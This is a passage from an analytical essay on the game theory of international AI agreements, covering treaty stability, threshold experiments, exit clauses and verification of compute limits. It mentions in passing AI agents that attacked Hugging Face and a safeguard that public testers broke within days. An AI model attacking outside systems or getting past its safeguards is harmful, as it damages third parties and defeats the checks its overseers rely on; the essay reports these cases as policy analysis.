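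This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose lax rules and end up with 4 when they could have had 7. If strict rules were worth more than 4 to each country, both would adopt them without any agreement. A firm's threat to move is therefore strongest where a government sees little danger at home and expects to gain much from the industry.

A country can weaken this threat by applying its rules to every company that sells there, wherever the company is based. A large market can sometimes set the standard for the whole world, because companies find it cheaper to make a single product. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. They doubt that the EU's AI Act will have the same effect, since Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided releasing some AI products in Europe.

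Lancieri and colleagues describe three other possible outcomes of the global game. Countries may keep separate rules and tolerate some evasion, harmonise their rules because the differences have become too costly, or insist on fully separate systems. Lancieri and colleagues expect a fragmented world with selective cooperation. Events in 2026 have mostly fit that expectation. The United States has relied on a voluntary accord, the European Union has its own law, and the US-China channel covers only incidents.

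Their model fits frontier AI less well in two respects. It starts from harm to a country's own citizens, which a government can often reduce by controlling what companies sell there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an internal OpenAI model that nobody could buy, so a sales rule would have come too late. Lancieri and colleagues also worry mainly that companies will push for light regulation. Some of the largest companies now ask for more regulation than the American government wants, so capture could also mean strict rules that suit the leading firms.

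Market size limits what most countries can demand. A country whose market is worth 3 to a developer cannot make it spend 4 on compliance, because the developer would rather leave. Four such countries with a common rule offer a market worth 12. If the countries enforce the rule and the developer has to pay the 4 only once, it gains more by complying than by leaving.

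## How many states will join an agreement, and what keeps them in it?

Countries that adopt a common rule can demand more of a developer than any of them could alone, but a country may do even better by staying out while the others adopt the rule. No court or government can make a sovereign state join a treaty or comply with it, so agreements between states have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps the agreement out of its own interest.

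Most of the theory comes from environmental economics. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. The usual test is whether the coalition of members is stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

### Three members out of ten

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each state decides whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to hold back, and each outsider decides for itself. Barrett assumes that members always keep their word, so the only problem is getting states to join and stay.

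Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that holds back gives up 5 units of benefit and provides 2 to every state, including itself. Holding back alone would leave it with a net loss of 3, so without a treaty no state does, and each gets 0. If all ten held back, each would get 20 − 5 = 15.

A treaty with ten members is unstable. A state that leaves saves 5 and loses 2, so its payoff rises from 15 to 18. The other nine carry on without it because they still get 13 each by holding back, which is better than 0. Each of them then has the same reason to leave.

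| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | (none outside) | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

States stop leaving once three members remain. If one of the three left, the other two would get −1 each by holding back, so they would stop doing so, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. If an outsider joined the three, its payoff would fall from 6 to 3. The stable treaty therefore has three members, who get 1 each, while the seven states outside get 6 each. Together the ten states get 45 of a possible 150.

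For any numbers that fit Barrett's model, the stable size of an agreement is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of the cost of restraint to its benefit to each state. Here the ratio is 5/2, or 2.5, so the stable size is three. The next table keeps the benefit at 2 and raises the cost.

| Cost of restraint | Stable members | Total if all ten hold back | Total under the stable treaty |
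|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 11 | 6 | 90 | 54 |
| 17 | 9 | 30 | 27 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Barrett concludes that states find it hardest to cooperate when they need it most. A treaty attracts every state only when there is little to gain from it. In an example with ten states, if cooperating costs each state 19, full cooperation is barely worthwhile. The other nine would give up if one left, and that prospect keeps everyone in. If the cost is 5, the others would carry on, so a state that leaves has no such collapse to fear.

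When the game is repeated, the limit is again three states. In the first section, two parties could keep each other from racing by threatening to race for ever after a single breach. Barrett objects that states able to negotiate a treaty can also renegotiate it. Suppose one of the ten cheats, then offers to make amends by holding back for a round while the others do not. The nine punishers would get 2 each in that round, but they would get 15 each if they forgave the cheat at once, so they would forgive it and the threat is empty. Among three states, punishing brings 2 each and forgiving only 1, so the threat is credible. Two patient states can always sustain full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but for some payoffs three cannot.

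The model is too pessimistic because it assumes that the remaining members regroup at once after a departure. Real governments may need years to renegotiate. If the nine others stopped holding back for one year before they agreed on a new treaty, the state that left would lose 15 in that year. It would then gain 3 a year, so it would need five more years to make up the loss. A state that expects a long breakdown may therefore stay in a large treaty that is unstable in the simple model.

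### Two large members and many small ones

Real states differ, and in frontier AI the differences are extreme. Suppose that only two of ten states, the United States and China, have frontier programmes. Restraint by either lowers its own payoff by 8 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 6. A state that holds back alone therefore ends up with −2. If both hold back, each gets 4, and the other eight states get 12 each without doing anything. If one then leaves the treaty, the other stops holding back too and both fall to 0, so the treaty is stable with two members. It also secures all the restraint available, since no other state has a frontier programme.

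Concentration of capability therefore removes most of the free-riding problem and leaves the two-party bargaining problem from the earlier sections. It also makes a third state with a capable developer more important than a hundred states without one. If that third state could offer the same restraint and gave up as much by doing so, its payoff would be 12 outside the treaty and only 10 inside.

The number of firms is small too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest AI companies, because only they can afford frontier training. This argument holds only while computing power remains the main source of progress. Cheaper training methods would bring in more developers, making the ten-state model a better guide than the two-state one.

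Climate economists have also suggested starting with the largest contributors. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with the twenty or so largest emitters, and predicts that even two or three competing treaties would reduce emissions. This approach only partly applies to AI. A treaty that covers half of all emissions prevents about half as much as a full treaty would. But if the danger from AI comes from the single most advanced system, a treaty that leaves out just one leading developer may prevent very little.

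A deal between two powers can also come before a wider one. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) mention in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* that the joint American and Chinese announcement on emissions is commonly read as an attempt to get less motivated states to act. For AI, the wider agreement could cover things that smaller states control, such as data centres on their territory.

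Paying other states to join enlarges the treaty only if the members who pay have some other reason to stay. In the ten-state example, a fourth member would need 3 in compensation, and its restraint would bring the three existing members 6 in total. They could pay and keep half the gain, which would leave each with 2. But any of them could then leave and get 6, because the remaining three would still find restraint worthwhile.

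### When everyone knows where the danger begins

In the cases discussed so far, each state's restraint adds the same benefit, however many others hold back. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) considers what happens if there is also a threshold beyond which a catastrophe occurs.

Suppose the ten states, with the same cost of 5 and benefit of 2, also face a disaster that costs each of them 20 unless all ten hold back. A full treaty still gives each state 15. A state that left would get 18 − 20 = −2, so no state leaves. Any loss above 3 would be enough to keep them in. A bad equilibrium remains in which nobody holds back, because one state cannot prevent the disaster alone. But the problem is now a stag hunt, and a treaty can give each state the assurance it needs that the others will hold back.

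Knowing the threshold for catastrophe is not always enough to keep countries in an agreement. In one of Barrett's examples, twenty countries can avert a catastrophe together, and the effort is worthwhile if the loss to each would be at least 50. But it is in each country's own interest to do its share only if the loss would be at least 420.5. Between these values, all twenty would be better off preventing the catastrophe, but no self-enforcing treaty achieves this. The gap exists because restraint also brings everyday benefits, and a country that leaves the treaty still benefits from the others' restraint. If averting the catastrophe were the only benefit, there would be no gap.

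Now suppose that nobody knows how many of the ten states must hold back to prevent disaster, and that every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each additional state that holds back lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 2 to each state. With the usual benefit of 2, a state gains 4 from holding back but gives up 5, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma again. A state that leaves the full treaty raises its payoff from 15 to 16, because it keeps the 5, loses 2 in benefits and accepts a 10% risk of losing 20. The stable treaty has only two members, which leaves the chance of disaster at 80%.

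### Four hundred students and a spinning wheel

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this prediction on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten, and nobody told them the game was about climate change.

Each player had €11 to spend on chips for the group and another €20 in reserve. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Each player therefore went home with €32.50 if all ten contributed 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody contributed.

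Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. Ten groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Ten others faced an uncertain loss of €10 to €20, ten faced an uncertain threshold of 100 to 200 chips, and the last ten faced both uncertainties. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after the players had contributed.

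| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others, but then gave about half as much. They gave less because, with an uncertain threshold, a €1 chip lowered the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth about €0.20 to the player who bought it and €2 to the group. Sixteen of these 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four had chances of between 7% and 20%, and none of them avoided it.

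Players were also more likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was certain. In that case 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged, whereas about four in five gave less when it was uncertain. In the groups that knew everything, both failures happened because a single player gave far less than promised. One defector can therefore bring down an agreement that needs every member, even when defecting is against the defector's own interest.

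Talking helped players cooperate. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which Barrett describes, six players with €40 each had to contribute €120 in total or run a 90% risk of losing what they had left. They could not communicate, and only half of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved their problem. If one player had refused to join, the other five could have contributed €84 in total and left the sixth to supply the remaining €36. The sixth would then have kept €4, instead of the €20 they would have kept as a member.

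States can still cooperate when the threshold is uncertain, if the uncertainty is small. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their laboratory results strongly supported the prediction. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises earlier experiments in which an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than no threshold at all.

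Nobody knows at what point AI development would lead to disaster. Governments have used 10²⁶ operations of training computation as a line for closer scrutiny, but Belfield explains that this figure is a proxy for capability and risk, and that regulators intend to raise it over time. A state that exceeds it by a tenth does not expect a disaster, so the line does not deter anyone as a known threshold for disaster would. Research that narrowed down which capabilities are dangerous could therefore help an agreement more than research showing that a disaster would be severe.

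The experiments support that conclusion only for parties that already take the danger seriously. Even the students who were unsure how large the loss would be knew it would be at least €10. Some governments may think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and a state that expects almost no loss has no reason to coordinate, even if everyone agrees on the threshold. States can also attach penalties to a treaty, an option the students did not have.

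### Clauses, trade bans and clubs

Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, which delays the treaty from taking effect until a set number of states have ratified it. In the ten-state example, a clause requiring all ten would deter free riding only if states expected it to be upheld, because a state that stayed out would then get 0 rather than 15. But if nine ratified and one refused, the nine could still get 13 each by going ahead, so they would have good reason to drop the clause. A requirement of three would be credible, but it would not improve on the stable treaty. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses usually help states to coordinate and do little to deter free riders.

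A clause that kept the agreement from taking effect until both the United States and China had joined would be easier to believe, because neither would want to accept costly limits alone. Each could then sign early without fear of being the only one bound.

Penalties for outsiders can do more. Suppose that each of the ten states gains 0.5 from trade with each other state, and that members refuse to trade with outsiders. If nine states are members, the last one loses 4.5 in trade by staying out. It would get 13.5 outside and 15 inside, so it joins. If only five states are members, a sixth would get 7.5 outside and 5 inside, because joining would end its trade with the four states that remain outside. The tipping point is eight members, after which the last two states also want to join. A minimum-participation clause set at eight would work well with the trade ban, since no state would have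 to give up trade until eight had joined.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, also conclude that linking trade to a public good at best creates a coordination game. Eichner and Pethig, in *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade*, find that trade can increase the number of members even without a ban. In the standard model they start from, a stable group has at most three members, but it can be much larger once countries trade fuel and goods on world markets. However, having more members is useful only if they also restrain themselves more.

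The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club based on a similar idea. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, says that members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders could not get, and that a country could join by adopting climate-friendly policies. A club of this kind offers states a separate benefit that they want and can lose, so it doesn't have to persuade them that the public good is worth contributing to.

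Access to advanced chips is the obvious benefit for an AI club to offer its members. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic regulation of frontier AI. This is more practical for chips than it would be for most goods, because only one to three companies worldwide carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. By comparison, the goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

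Such a club might suit states that want chips and have no frontier developers, because certification would require little of them. It fits China poorly because the United States already withholds its most advanced chips from China, which is much of the penalty for staying outside. Chips could draw China in only if joining ended the restrictions, and that offer becomes less attractive with each year of progress in China's own chip industry.

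Denying chips to outsiders has one advantage over an ordinary trade ban, because it also makes them less able to compete in an AI race. Members hurt themselves when they refuse to trade with a state that leaves the agreement, so they may be tempted to forgive it, but that benefit gives them a reason to keep the chip restriction. The companies that lose sales will still press for exceptions.

### Why Montreal held and Kyoto did not

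Two environmental treaties show the importance of payoffs and penalties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it and all UN members later ratified it. Developed countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for developed countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Barrett attributes the protocol's failure mainly to the lack of an enforcement mechanism.

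The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members. Without this restriction, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone part of its benefit. Keeping the restriction was therefore in the members' interest, which gave outsiders reason to believe that members would do so. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable measure, although delegates had suggested the Montreal Protocol as a model for the climate talks.

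The trade ban does not explain the whole difference. Barrett points out that the benefits of banning these chemicals were so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The negotiators still had to win over the poorer countries with payments and stop production from moving abroad. Climate negotiators had to ask for something that was in few countries' individual interest. Because the problems differed as well as the treaties, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of the benefits and costs of acting.

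Some AI measures resemble the ozone case. A government that fears theft of model weights has reason to make its developers protect them, whatever other governments do. A cap on training is closer to the climate case, because a state that adopts one by itself restricts its own developers and may lose its lead.

### Does good compliance mean that a treaty works?

States obey most of the treaties they join. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes took this as evidence that treaties don't need sanctions, which few treaties authorise and states seldom use. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued instead that states comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, and that they avoid more demanding treaties because they are unwilling or unable to enforce them.

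A cap on AI training could achieve perfect compliance without having any effect. If the largest run planned for next year uses 10²⁷ operations, for example, no one would violate a limit of 10²⁸. Compliance is informative only when compared with what the parties would have done without the agreement. Similarly, if all six companies in the September White House accord appoint auditors and board committees, we will learn little about whether they would accept a limit on speed.

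Barrett thinks both sides in this dispute missed part of the problem. In his model, every member is assumed to comply, yet only three of the ten states join, so free riding can defeat a treaty even if no member cheats. He also argues that a penalty strong enough to keep states in a treaty is strong enough to make them comply, because the worst a member can do by cheating is behave as if it had left.

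That last step assumes that the others notice. A departure is public, but a state that trains a model in secret faces no penalty until someone detects it. For AI, deterring exit and deterring cheating are therefore separate tasks. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* also separates them, listing incentives to join with deep commitments, to remain, and to comply.

### How should a limit on AI end?

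A government is more willing to accept a limit if it knows how the limit will end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how a cap on the computing power developers may use to train a model would end. He supposes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some states outside the agreement could still build frontier AI with difficulty, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. Under these assumptions, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

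Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its aim. They deal mostly with a state that wants to leave early.

| Treaty | Notice that a state has to give | States that have used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
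| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | One year, after the first four years | None |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | None |

Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state judges for itself whether this has happened, so the condition restrains it only lightly. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't recognise its departure.

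States could sometimes still get out of an agreement that has no exit clause. Under treaty law, the parties can end an agreement by common consent, and one party can sometimes withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would probably count as such a change.

An AI cap also needs conditions for relaxing it, because the signatories give up large benefits while it lasts. Finke rates candidate conditions on how accurately each would track the real danger, how easily the parties could tell whether it had been met, and how much freedom it would leave each state.

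| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
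| Conditions that the parties set later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

These ratings reflect one researcher's judgement of each option's strengths and weaknesses. A fixed end date is simple and has many precedents, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race as soon as the limit expired. If the limit instead ended after a period without incidents, anyone who wanted it to continue could sabotage that period, and the safety of systems built under a cap may be weak evidence about the larger ones that would follow. A global project would ease the race between companies, but states might never agree to create an institution that could become more powerful than they are.

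Progress in safety comes closest to what the parties care about, but it is hard to define. They could ask a council of experts whether the danger has fallen far enough to relax the treaty's limit, though governments might distrust a body with that much influence over their policies. They could instead require a practical test. Finke gives the example of a safeguard that withstood about 3,000 hours of attacks, meaning that no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

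Finke recommends that the parties impose the limit immediately and write the conditions later, because nobody can yet write good ones. States did something similar for the ozone layer when they committed to research in the Vienna Convention and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops too quickly for states to postpone the limits as well as the conditions. Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

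### Why four months' notice?

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He bases this figure on what he considers the most likely reason for leaving, which is that a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The signatories would need to be free of the limit before that state could overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Four months' notice would therefore expire at about the time the outsider's data centre could open. This is fairly short for an international agreement, as only 28% of the 86 agreements in one study had notice periods of four months or less.

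The calculation assumes that the signatories discover the outsider's new data centre immediately. If they took two months to discover it, they would remain bound for two months after it opened. They would probably still be ahead, because they already have data centres and the outsider would need months to train its model. Reliable tracking of large chip purchases would give earlier warning and allow a longer notice period. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

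Notice also protects the members that stay. If a state announces its departure four months ahead, its rivals can prepare to resume on the same day, so it gains little of the head start that the firm in Fudenberg and Koh's paper got by racing in secret. A state that wants a head start would cheat instead of giving notice.

The end of the five years creates a different risk. If every party must approve the new conditions, a state that expects to win a renewed race can reject each proposal until the agreement expires. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions on behalf of all. States outside that group could no longer block a decision, but if they considered the conditions too lax or too strict, they could leave the agreement four months later.

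## What must each side be able to check before it signs?

If a state cheats instead of giving notice, the others have to find out for themselves, and how good they need to be at it depends on what cheating is worth. Let *G* be a party's gain from cheating, *L* its loss if the others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating brings *G* − *pL* on average, so a party that follows its own interest complies when

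*G* ≤ *pL*.

If cheating brings a gain of 10 and getting caught brings a loss of 40, the chance of detection must be at least 25% to deter cheating. Slow detection gives a cheater time to build a longer lead. If that lead doubles the gain to 20, the chance must be at least 50%. If it raises the gain above 40, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

### How fast must detection be?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to two countries that agree to pause AI development. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, and 1 if the other finds out and restarts its own programme. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7, and discovery lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

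At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. The pause holds only because neither government thinks cheating is worth the risk. To cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most either would pay for in the example.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time there also is to respond to a secret programme. A country might, for example, start six months behind and need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, a secret programme that starts later will advance faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

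| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At a rate of 0.032, monitoring would expose a secret programme after 31 months on average. An open race is worth 1 to each country, so from about month 19 both would rather race than pay for monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring could extend the pause to about month 32, while doubling it would prevent the pause from starting.

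Close rivals have less time. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Verified safety research on both sides helps because it makes the pause more valuable, and in one version of the example it extends the pause to month 25.5.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and assumed that a country gains something decisive by overtaking a frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, however, the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after restarting on schedule. The dates therefore matter less than the trend, which is that an agreement freezing AI models but not chip stocks needs better monitoring every year.

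### When inspectors see too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Rival states may worry more about what inspectors learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this worry is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would do better to use the information to attack or out-arm it.

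As a made-up example, suppose the chance of detection must be at least 50%, and keeping an AI agreement is worth 10 to the state monitoring it.

| What the monitoring state can see | Chance of detecting cheating | Its payoff if it exploits what it learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what satellites and spies find | 20% | 4 | The monitored state would cheat |
| Chip counts and power use as well | 60% | 8 | The agreement holds |
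| Model weights and training code as well | 95% | 13 | The monitoring state would exploit its access |

If chip counts and power use alone were worth 11 to the monitoring state, no level of access would work. If access revealed only whether the other side was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would know about a breach at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement.

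Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it did allow never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were, while France refused to rely on German promises without inspections. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself, and they accepted inspections only when they thought the risk to their secrets was mild.

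These cases are good evidence that fear of exposure can block an agreement, but weaker evidence that it is the main obstacle, because earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home resist arms control because inspections that are safe enough for one side are too weak to convince the other. Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can enable arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Both sides also have to want a deal, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out about nuclear talks.

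### Data centres, weights and methods

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to monitor because, like warships, they are big, few in number and slow to build. But a visit still reveals the layout of the power supply and cooling, which would help an attacker.

Model weights are much more sensitive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that anyone with access to them can copy them without the physical obstacles that protect uranium or plutonium, though the largest models take up terabytes, which may make a copy easier to notice. According to Chatham House, third-party access to training processes is as unacceptable to China as access to weights. Training methods may be the hardest to protect during an inspection, because an inspector who understands a new method can't forget it.

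Companies may already be losing some of these secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. If that is right, each government may already learn a good deal about the other's programme through spying, and inspections would expose less than they seem to. Better security would protect the weights but make each side more dependent on inspections for information about the other.

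An inspector does not need to hand over weights or methods to answer the questions that matter. In a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks:

- whether the developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it declared
- whether the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a given test result
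- whether declared work accounts for all the computing done in known data centres
- whether anyone has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips

Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an outside evaluator to shorten the delay before a rival notices that a company is racing. The evaluator would need to see the company's current training runs, its total use of chips and the test results of its unreleased models. It could then tell the rival only whether the company was keeping to the agreed pace. The rival would have to trust the evaluator, or the equipment that produced the answer.

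### What can states check today?

| Subject | What is possible now | What is still a proposal or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Chip locations | Tracing most frontier chips to the company that owns them | A register that follows every chip from the factory |
| Large data centres | Finding them with satellite images, permits and company documents | Finding small sites reliably |
| Declared training runs | Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence | Devices that confirm what chips computed without revealing secrets |
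| Test results | Letting outside evaluators run tests | Proof, acceptable to a rival, that the tested model is the one in use |
| Incidents | Reports from victims, staff and evaluators | Confirmation that a developer has reported every serious near miss |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch found the facilities that hold 15% of the world total, although it looked only for large ones and used public sources. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

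New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verification and enforcement. They conclude that states could track new chips and supervise known facilities even if dangerous AI came to need much less computing power, but that finding hidden chips would become impractical. Yet the proposals focus more on known facilities than on hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or political resistance.

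A strict agreement would require states to verify much more than satellites can reliably detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those above 10²². Any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Satellites can reliably find only sites about 600 times that size or larger, so finding smaller ones would depend on declarations, sales records, informants, inspections and intelligence. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but no state has tried it, and they admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

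Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology for known facilities. They describe six ways to check compliance. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, and states could start using them with little preparation. The other three use security features in chips, devices that examine data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could evade these three until engineers have done much more research and testing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's traffic when the two sides have no processor they both trust.

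Several weak checks can together make detection likely. If independent methods each have a 25% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 58% with three methods and 82% with six. But the three methods that rely on people are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

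Even perfect verification of a training limit would not show that a model was safe, because the size of a training run is only a proxy for danger, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes. Tests of finished models cannot yet show this either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors compare physical measurements with objective standards, while AI researchers have no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. Two governments could therefore agree on a model's test score and still disagree about whether to allow its release.

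Modest agreements can start with existing ways of checking compliance. The incident channel needs no new devices, although neither side could be sure of hearing about an accident that stayed inside a laboratory. A cap on very large training runs looks feasible if the parties can account for most chips and open their biggest data centres to inspection. A ban that also covers small clusters is much harder to verify. A paper from the Hoover Institution goes further and recommends that governments aim for transparency and accountability in frontier AI development instead of trying to prevent it.

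### How much would the first defector gain?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers a way to compare agreements by how well they survive a breach. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed technology that puts a security processor in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip. The processor could prove to others what the chip had done, or block forbidden uses.

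In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two powers, and winning an AI race is worth *U*. A catastrophe and a lost race are both worth 0. If one power breaks the agreement, the other follows as soon as it finds out. Let *d* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first defector wins if it does not. Neither power gains by defecting as long as

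*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

Detection matters in this model because it limits *w*. If the other side notices a defection at once, *w* stays near 50%, but a defector that works unseen for a year may have much better odds. The next table gives the highest *w* at which the agreement still holds.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
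| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, an agreement can hold even if detection is fairly slow. If winning is worth 2, the same agreement fails once the first defector has slightly better than even odds of winning. Governments that see superintelligence as a decisive prize therefore need much faster verification than those that expect an ordinary commercial advantage.

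If the security processor only reports violations, each side finds out quickly, which keeps *w* low. But both sides still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could lead to a sudden and dangerous race. If the processor blocks violations, cheating is harder, but a state that got around the block would face rivals whose own chips were still restricted, so its chance of winning could be much higher.

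A leader applies the same test before it joins. If it has an 80% chance of winning a race worth 1.5, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing brings an expected 1.08 and the agreement only 1. The leader would join only if the other side offered concessions worth at least 0.08, or if it believed the risk was above about 17%.

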